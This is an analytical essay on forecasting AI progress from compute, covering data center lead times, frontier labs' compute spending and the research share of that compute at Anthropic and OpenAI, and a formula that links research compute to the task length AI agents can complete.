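- Investors may not need to wait for a finished product. Better benchmarks, or a reliable formula linking compute to economic value, could tell them earlier whether a larger system will pay.
- Companies can shorten lead times, as xAI did in Memphis, for example by applying for permits before the money arrives. A government could go further with an emergency program.
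- AI systems and robots may speed up design and construction, though Epoch AI called this very speculative.
- Lead times may grow more slowly than assumed. The essay allows that each tenfold increase might add four months instead of eight, although its forecast uses a full year. In the simple model, eight months per tenfold puts the trillion-dollar date at about 2034, and four months puts it at about 2032.

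Epoch AI also warned that it could have missed other bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train enough construction workers, which would make the slowdown worse. It was confident only about the direction. The forecast concerns a lab's total compute, so a lab could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its machines.

### Has growth slowed?

The simple model predicts little slowdown by the end of 2026. It has growth falling from 2.2-fold a year to about 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the third and 1.5-fold in the fifth. The first-year difference is too small to see in data this rough, and actual growth has been much faster than 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a running list of its findings, includes estimates of both labs' spending as of November 2026.

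| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | About 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | About 3-fold | Estimate of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's data center power | About 3-fold | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| New AI compute added worldwide each quarter | About 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Record computing capacity at one site | About 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
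| Record power capacity at one site | About 2.3-fold | Since mid-2024 |

The OpenAI spending row is the closest match for the forecast, because Epoch AI derived its 2.2-fold rate from OpenAI's spending, which was about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion in 2026, roughly twice what the forecast implied. Higher prices explain part of the jump, since chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. But even if OpenAI had paid 30% more for every machine, a threefold rise in spending would still mean about 2.4 times as much compute.

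A lab can add compute faster than new data centers can be built, because it can rent machines that already exist. In May 2026, Anthropic made a deal with SpaceX for all of the first Colossus data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built for itself. The deal involved no construction, so it added nothing to the world's total compute. The lead-time argument is about construction, so growth in that total is a fairer test of it than any single lab's growth.

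Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after Nvidia released the H100, but growth slowed sharply before Epoch AI made its forecast. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any further slowdown may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

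In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of global AI compute at seven months. The latest figure is nine months, but it covers only the compute the industry adds each quarter, so the difference between the two isn't evidence of a slowdown. Growth in the total has slowed a little, from threefold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, but additions growing at a steady rate would produce about the same result. Suppose the world had 1 unit of compute at the end of 2024 and 3 at the end of 2025, so that the industry added 2. If it adds 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 5 units, the total reaches 8, which is 2.7 times the 2025 total. The fall from threefold to 2.6-fold is mostly the 2023 surge fading out of the total.

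Growth in computing capacity at the largest single site has not slowed noticeably either. In August 2024 the largest site, a Google one, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the first site with 300,000 followed in June 2025. Newer chips are more efficient, so power at the largest site has grown more slowly than computing capacity, doubling every ten months.

A slowdown is more visible in the labs' plans than in their results. OpenAI has projected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that OpenAI projected $121 billion of compute spending by 2028. If that is for 2028 alone, spending would grow only about 1.6-fold a year after 2026, which happens to match the simple model's third year. OpenAI's plan to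 spend about $600 billion by 2030 would leave room for growth of less than 30% a year after 2028. OpenAI has revised its plans before, but these suggest that the forecast may be right about slower growth, even though it started from the wrong level.

The trillion-dollar date is less useful than the growth rates because it depends on what the dollars measure. Epoch AI's $15 billion is close to what OpenAI was paying for compute in a year, and a lab that rents pays only part of the cost of the machines each year. *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $70 billion to build, and $1 trillion would buy about 26 gigawatts. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and then grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would pass 26 gigawatts around the end of 2029.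 One lab could therefore be using compute that cost a trillion dollars to build several years before 2035, even with a clear slowdown.

Anthropic and OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute may limit their growth first. They ran perhaps 15 to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of it. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the past year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, early in 2029. Well before then, they would struggle to take more machines from others, and their growth would have to fall toward the world's. For the labs to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

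### How often capacity arrives on time

Microsoft provided the clearest recent evidence of late deliveries. It forecast more than $50 billion in capital spending for the three months to September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts the figure reflected delays in capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies. If late deliveries caused the whole shortfall, they affected about a tenth of the quarter's planned spending.

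The delays did little visible damage. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, earned $33.17 billion in the quarter, compared with the $32.32 billion analysts had expected. Microsoft also added 24 data centers, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on the same results. It expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter. All of this fits a delay of some months better than a loss of capacity.

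Microsoft has been wrong about the timing of supply before. In mid-2025 Hood expected its capacity shortage to ease during the financial year that ended in June 2026. She had dropped that expectation by October 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), and a year later she said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Slow building or unexpectedly strong demand can make a shortage last a year longer than planned, and Microsoft had both.

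The mix of Microsoft's spending also helps show when new compute will arrive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the hyperscalers' spending goes on leases and power contracts for later years. Chips, by contrast, can be running within months. About half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 went on processors, and a year later about three-quarters of $45.2 billion went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Spending on such equipment therefore roughly doubled, to about $34 billion, while spending on everything else fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. The increase suggests much more compute in 2027, although higher memory prices also raised the cost of the chips. The fall in other spending may mean less new building for 2028, but the late deliveries could explain some of it if Microsoft counts leased sites as spending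 only when the leases begin.

Most of the capacity that neoclouds have contracted to supply does not exist yet. CoreWeave's backlog is roughly ten times the $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue it expects for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave had raised that forecast, according to the same article, so it was delivering at least as fast as it had expected. Nscale had barely begun to deliver by the end of August 2026. Anthropic, a buyer, likewise has leases that have not started, for buildings and machines still to come.

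Some of these contracts may end before the machines arrive. In November 2026 Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its neocloud suppliers, including CoreWeave, IREN, Lambda and Nscale. Microsoft had not decided which to stop using, and it did not confirm the review. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft was winding down its use of Oracle's AI cloud after they did not renew a contract. Losing Microsoft would be a severe blow to Nscale, which has only two main customers.

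A canceled contract affects the world's compute less than it affects the companies that signed it. While compute is scarce, another customer will usually take the chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus. The world's total compute depends mostly on chip production and available power. Cancellations would reduce it if many buyers left at once, or if chips sat in warehouses waiting for unfinished data centers.

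These cases are not enough to calculate an on-time rate. That would require a list of projects with the dates their owners first announced, and a later check of each. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits, and its data could eventually support such a list. Its *AI data centers* reports that the data covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute by September 2026, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, compared with two to three years in the 2025 estimates. The newer figure may be too favorable because slow projects, such as a site that breaks ground in 2025 and opens in 2030, do not count toward the average until they finish.

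Satellite images are also a limited check on contracts. They show construction, cooling equipment and power connections, but not who will use the machines or whether the chips inside are running. More than half of global AI compute is outside the sites Epoch AI tracks.

Outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 1.4 and 1.9 respectively a year earlier. Amazon was aiming to bring 1 gigawatt of its Trainium chips online for Anthropic in 2026. If the labs are well short of those figures at the end of the year and still complain of a shortage, late delivery will be the likely reason.

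The faster compute is growing, the larger the shortfall a delay causes. If a lab quadruples its compute every year and everything it ordered arrives three months late, it has about 30% less compute than planned on any given date. World compute doubles every nine months, so the same delay would leave the world with about 20% less. In both cases, compute reaches each planned level three months late, so a forecast of physical compute shifts by only three months. The effect is larger if late power or buildings also hold up the next order, and Epoch AI's forecast assumes that delays accumulate in this way.

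### How many years ahead a contract informs

A contract for existing machines, like Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, affects compute within months, so it provides little advance notice. Most of the useful information comes from contracts for capacity that will start within one to two years. Anthropic signs 12 to 18 months before it can use new machines, and the largest sites take less than two years to build. At that stage, the supplier usually has a site and a claim on power, and the remaining risk is mainly a delay of one or two quarters.

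Contracts for power and buildings set a rough upper limit on the compute a lab can run two to three years ahead. A lab without a power connection today is unlikely to have a gigawatt running in 2028 unless it rents capacity from another company. The contracts do not set a lower limit, because the supplier may still fail to raise money and nobody has yet chosen or priced all the chips.

A lab's contracts are weak evidence of how much compute will physically exist more than three years out. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so the world's chip supply in 2031 depends on what chipmakers decide to build in 2026 and 2027. A lab's purchase plans affect that supply only if they lead a chipmaker to expand.

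Satellite images become better evidence than contracts once construction starts, usually less than two years before a site opens. After that, the contract is mainly useful for identifying the customer, which matters for forecasts of AI progress because the same building could serve a frontier lab's research or a cloud company's ordinary customers.

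## How much contracted compute goes into building new models

Only the compute a lab uses for research leads directly to more capable AI, so a forecaster needs to know what share of the lab's compute that is and whether it is rising or falling.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 80 of them for research. A year later it has 300 units, but serving its many customers leaves only half, or 150, for research. Total compute has tripled, while research compute has grown about 1.9-fold (150 / 80). In general, the growth factor for research compute equals the growth factor for total compute, multiplied by the new research share and divided by the old one.

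If a lab's compute triples every year, a drop in research's share from 80% to 50% puts research compute about five months behind where it would have been, whether the drop takes one year or four. Once the share settles, research compute again grows as fast as the total, so the delay stops growing. Research compute would shrink over a year only if the share fell from 80% to below about 27% in that year.

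### Anthropic's split

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best evidence on a frontier lab, but it is easy to misread. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and had a cost of revenue (what it spends to deliver the things it sells) of $2.4 billion. These add up to $12.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the compute bill for the same six months at $8.945 billion, so the two figures cannot both be parts of it. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including researchers' pay.

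The $2.4 billion is more useful. If all of it was compute, Anthropic had about $6.5 billion of compute left for research and everything else. Kahn also reports that cost of revenue grew 135%, so the same subtraction works for a year earlier. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training models and had a gross margin of 40%, which implies about $2.7 billion of inference costs on $4.5 billion of revenue.

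| Period | Compute bill | Serving paying customers | Research and other uses | Share for research and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | About $1.0 billion | About $1.3 billion | About 56% |
| All of 2025 | $6.8 billion | About $2.7 billion | About $4.1 billion | About 60% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | About $2.4 billion | About $6.5 billion | About 73% |

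On these numbers, rapid customer growth did not crowd out research at Anthropic. The research share of its compute rose while revenue grew 14-fold. Compute for research and other uses grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the total compute bill grew 3.8-fold.

If cost of revenue excludes free use of Claude, the last column is an upper limit on the research share. Some companies count the cost of serving free users as marketing, and the figures quoted from the prospectus do not list that cost separately. If free users took half as much compute as paying users in the first half of 2026, the research share would fall from 73% to about 60%.

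Anthropic's own use of Claude is harder to classify. When a researcher has Claude write code for an experiment, that counts as inference, but its purpose is to build the next model. Such use may be growing quickly. Rijo quotes a warning in the amended prospectus that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Other internal projects have nothing to do with building models. In September 2026, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological data, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors. They used 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Even at $50 per million tokens, the list price for output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, that would cost about $10,500.

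The third quarter is less clear. If serving customers still cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the first half, it cost about $2.5 billion, and the other three-quarters of the $9.86 billion compute bill went to research and other uses. But about half of the bill was for expensive short-term compute, which may have raised serving costs. If they doubled to 30 cents per dollar, the share for research and other uses was about half.

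Anthropic's choice to spend so much on research is evidence about its expectations. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and it says customers want more compute than it has. It could have sold more by moving machines out of research, so its managers presumably thought better models were worth more than those sales. That choice fits fast AI progress, but a lab might make it even if progress were slow, because customers can leave for a rival with a slightly better model. The $7 is also an average, and additional sales might have earned much less per dollar.

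### OpenAI's split

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and inference took the other half. OpenAI serves around a billion people, while about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI therefore runs more inference that brings in little or no money.

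OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. Assuming research used 70% of the 2024 total, research compute grew about 2.9-fold. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and splits it evenly between research and inference, research would get about $25 billion, three times the 2025 amount. Even if inference took 70%, research would get $15 billion, or 1.8 times the 2025 amount. At higher prices, these sums would buy fewer machines.

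Comparisons between the two labs also depend on how they account for models that cloud companies host. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the compute behind sales of Claude through these companies and counts all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of its models and took 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, and this choice may change its compute estimates by 10 to 25%.

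A lab's research share also depends on whether its compute total includes the machines that cloud companies use to run its models. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft runs OpenAI models on machines equal to about a quarter of OpenAI's own compute. Including them would cut OpenAI's research share in 2025 from 50% to 40%. Cloud-hosted use made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute that year, and leaving it out would raise Anthropic's research share from 60% to 67%. A lab may be unable to move these machines to research, because the cloud company controls them.

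### The labs' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 cover all their uses of compute. Epoch AI gives each estimate a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
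| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is among the more reliable ones because it starts from the company's own power figures. To convert them into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new machines each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. As a check, it also estimated the number of machines from OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices at the time, which gave 1.64 million, close to the first result. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power figures imply about 384,000 machines and the spending figures about 506,000. As a result, OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

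The evidence on the other labs is less direct:

- For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival has reasons to shade such a number. It is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Late growth or cheaper chips could explain the gap. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.
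- Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and that half also runs some of DeepMind's models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal products.
- Outside estimates from mid-2025 divide Meta's compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since shifted its priorities toward frontier AI, and it rents machines from other companies too.

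xAI's total may have changed most since then. The Colossus data center that Anthropic rented in May 2026 had about half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, though xAI was planning a large expansion at a second site.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's working AI compute if new chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 51% if they take two quarters. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of that compute. The rest goes to other language-model developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommendation systems, robotics, biology, and audio and video generation.

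OpenAI's and Anthropic's research used a much smaller share of the world's working compute, 10 to 13%. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, estimated by applying their 2025 research shares of 50% and 60% to the machines they had at the end of that year.

Industry-wide capital spending is a poor guide to frontier research over the next few years. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar has bought roughly 30% more computing power every year. These trends suggest that the world's compute will grow two- to threefold a year. But a lab can grow much faster than that by outbidding other users, and a boom in advertising systems could raise capital spending without speeding up frontier research. Even if the world's compute stopped growing for a year, OpenAI and Anthropic could double theirs by raising their combined share from 15–20%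 to 30–40%.

The world's compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's grew faster, but the share it used for research fell. Assuming that share was 70% in 2024, OpenAI's research compute grew about as fast as the world's total compute. A forecaster who used the industry total to estimate this growth would have been about right by luck, because ignoring OpenAI's faster growth roughly offset ignoring its falling research share.

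Capital spending will become a better guide to the labs' compute growth once they can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the industry's compute. Even then, flat spending would not stop growth immediately, because the industry would keep adding machines every year, and the new ones would be better than the existing ones.

### Customers compete with research and pay for it

In the short run, customers and research compete for the same machines. In March 2025, a trend for making cartoon-style images with ChatGPT brought OpenAI a million new users in one hour. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division and slowed the release of new features. A year later, growing demand strained Anthropic's capacity, and the company had five major outages in a month.

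Over a longer period, customers pay for research compute. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2025, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by only about $0.1 billion, so investors had to fund nearly all of the $1.3 billion it spent on compute for research and other uses. In the first half of 2026, the surplus was about $13.9 billion, more than twice the $6.5 billion Anthropic spent on compute for those uses.

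A burst of demand can slow research this year and speed it up next year, which matters for forecasts. If a lab has 100 machines and uses 30 to serve customers, a sudden doubling of demand immediately takes another 30 from research. The extra revenue can pay for many more machines, but ordinary capacity takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

A lab can shorten the wait by renting compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but this lowers its profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts also lowered its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter. If competition keeps pushing prices down, the revenue from each machine that serves customers will pay for fewer research machines.

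Weak demand could temporarily increase research compute. A lab would still owe its minimum commitments, and it would likely put idle machines to work on research. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If growth slowed much further, the share of Anthropic's compute going to research might rise even as its finances worsened. This would last only as long as Anthropic could pay its suppliers, and it would probably sign fewer contracts for later years.

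### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know more about a lab's total compute than about how the lab uses it. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to keep publishing results, so anyone can repeat the subtraction above if it continues to report compute and cost of revenue separately. The difference will still combine research with free use and other internal projects. It also won't separate experiments from the final training of a model, which matters because Epoch AI found that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

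According to Cape Fear Advisors, a leaked audited statement for 2025 shows that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron published the statement, and the *Financial Times* verified it. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. These totals show the scale of OpenAI's compute bill, but not how much of it went to research and how much to serving customers.

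Some smaller companies have disclosed more. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their research compute spending directly from the documents they published. Google and Meta disclose so little that outsiders have to estimate the size of their labs before they can estimate the research share, and for DeepMind the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom.

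Contracts add little evidence about how labs split compute between building new models and other uses, because a lab can change how it uses a machine long after signing. A change in the split would show up first in quarterly results, as cost of revenue growing faster or slower than the compute bill. Forecasters can make that comparison for Anthropic now, and they may be able to do so for OpenAI after its own share sale, which Parekh expects in 2027.

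## How much capability more compute buys

More research compute lets a lab train larger models and run more experiments to find better training methods. Forecasting what a lab's models will do from growth in its compute requires a formula that covers both effects. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives one for the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete. The formula is simple enough to check by hand, but evidence from 2026 already contradicts part of it.

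### From compute to time horizon

The formula relates four quantities:

- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability.
- C is the compute a lab uses to train a model.
- E is the compute it uses for experiments.
- A measures how good the lab's methods, or algorithms, are. A doubles when new methods reach the same result with half the training compute.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on A multiplied by C. Doubling the training compute therefore helps exactly as much as finding a method that is twice as efficient. In terms of growth rates:

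growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so something that quadruples every year grows twice as fast as something that doubles every year. Gamma (γ) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same.

Better methods come from experiments, and good ideas get harder to find as the methods improve:

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

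Here λ (lambda) sets how much extra experimental compute helps, and β (beta) sets how quickly ideas run out. A lab with a fixed amount of experimental compute improves its methods by a smaller percentage each year. To keep up a steady percentage rate, it has to keep adding compute. If its experimental compute grows steadily, the rate of improvement settles within months at:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

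Finally, suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of the lab's total research compute, R. Then C and E both grow as fast as R, and the equations combine into the main result:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The 1 represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents better methods. The model treats γ and λ/β as constants, so halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

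Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. If research compute quadruples every year, it doubles twice a year, so the horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year, or once every seven months, which was the actual pace from 2019 to 2025. If research compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

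The table applies the same multiplier to growth rates that have come up in the labs' contracts and accounts.

| Growth of research compute per year | Horizon doubles every | Horizon after two years | Where a similar rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 12 times as long | Anthropic's compute spending since 2023 |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 7 times as long | OpenAI's research compute in 2025 |
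| 2.5-fold | 10 months | 5 times as long | Anthropic's signed contracts, next 12 months |
| 1.75-fold | 17 months | 2.7 times as long | Anthropic's signed contracts, late 2027 to 2030 |

The last two rows cover only what Anthropic has signed so far and use total compute, so they are not forecasts. But they show how much the horizon's growth would slow if the contracts stopped growing. At 1.75-fold growth, the horizon would take more than two years to grow as much as it does in one year at fourfold growth.

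The formula also estimates the effect of a single large purchase. If a lab trains a model with ten times the compute and unchanged methods, the horizon grows 10^0.454, or 2.8-fold, equal to about ten months of progress at the seven-month pace. If the lab also runs ten times as many experiments and waits for the better methods that result, the horizon grows about 7.7-fold, equal to about 20 months.

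### The test on two model families

The derivation requires γ to stay constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues inferred that it does because METR's horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. They reconstructed the compute figures from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. If γ had been shrinking, horizon growth should have slowed while compute kept growing at the same rate.

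They also checked it directly, using model families in which the developer kept the methods the same and varied the compute. Within such a family, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with slope γ. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

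This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. After each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how much compute an ideally balanced training run would have needed to reach the same result, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

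Some of the flattening remained after the correction. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972, and Whitfill and colleagues regard the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive. The test also covers only half of the formula, the effect of spending more on training with fixed methods. It does not measure whether more experiments produce better methods at the assumed rate. Better methods account for about half of the predicted growth, and most of a lab's research compute goes into finding them.

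Their estimate of algorithmic progress shows how loose the link is. They subtracted the growth that training compute can explain from the growth in METR's horizons and attributed the rest to better methods. They estimate that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep rising at the rate it had since 2018, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 level. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

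They found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, because AI makes more of the necessary progress before the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests they might, that two-year delay becomes seven.

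A rough calculation reproduces the 2029 date. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, takes 6.2 more doublings, or 3.6 years at seven months each. About two of those doublings would remain at the start of 2028. For the horizon to reach a month only in 2033, it would have to grow from 2028 at roughly a quarter of its old rate.

The delay depends on how much further the time horizon has to grow when spending slows. Epoch AI forecasts that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute, which would have a similar effect. But if the horizon grows much faster than the old trend before 2028, the slowdown will come too late to affect when AI can do month-long tasks.

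### Faster progress than the formula allows

That seems to be happening. In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with a larger one (METR 2026). The time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks alone moved that estimate by a fifth, so the trend can't be measured very precisely. Still, at 131 days the horizon grows almost sevenfold a year, and by the formula research compute would have to grow about ninefold a year to cause that. OpenAI's research compute grew perhaps threefold in 2025, and Anthropic's compute for research and other uses grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026.

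METR has had trouble measuring the trend since then. On May 8, 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best models had reached about 16 hours by then, their horizon was almost three times what seven-month doublings from GPT-5 imply. After another 3.4 doublings at 131 days each, they would reach month-long tasks in the summer of 2027, before any slowdown in OpenAI's projected spending.

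Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four other measures of capability. For all three, the best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that trend was two to three times steeper. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may be slower elsewhere.

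Reinforcement learning may account for much of this. In this later stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Labs began with small amounts of it, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. That growth has to end when reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, therefore predicts that the pace will likely slow in 2026 or 2027.

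*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the clearest evidence that little of the recent gain in capabilities came from larger training runs. Kaplan wrote on December 4 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

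Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs should pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objected, among other things, that models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had similarly noted in February that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, though larger initial training runs still helped.

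The roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic owned or rented at the end of 2025 could have done 10^26 operations in about a day at full speed, or three days at a third of full speed. Even at the slower speed, a run of that size would use less than 1% of the company's yearly capacity. Labs must therefore be signing contracts mainly for experiments, large-scale reinforcement learning, their own AI agents and their customers, with final training runs a small part of the total.

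This undermines the assumption that training runs and experiments grow together. Suppose Anthropic's training runs stayed the same size while its experiments quadrupled every year. The 1 in the formula would drop out, leaving a multiplier of 0.454 × 0.95, or 0.43, and the horizon would double only every 14 months. Anthropic's progress has been far faster. Either experimental compute yields much more than the formula assumes, or something else is also improving the methods. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with compute going more to experiments than to larger training runs.

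### When AI does part of the research

The most likely missing input is AI itself. The main formula assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods ever faster without more hardware, so their formula would no longer be valid if one began.

One of their appendices adds researchers as a second input. It assumes that labor accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to new methods, and that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because headcount grows slowly. If AI agents counted as researchers and made the lab's effective labor grow tenfold a year while its research compute quadrupled, halving compute growth would cut horizon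 growth by only 28% in the same equation.

The best evidence on how much AI already contributes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work.

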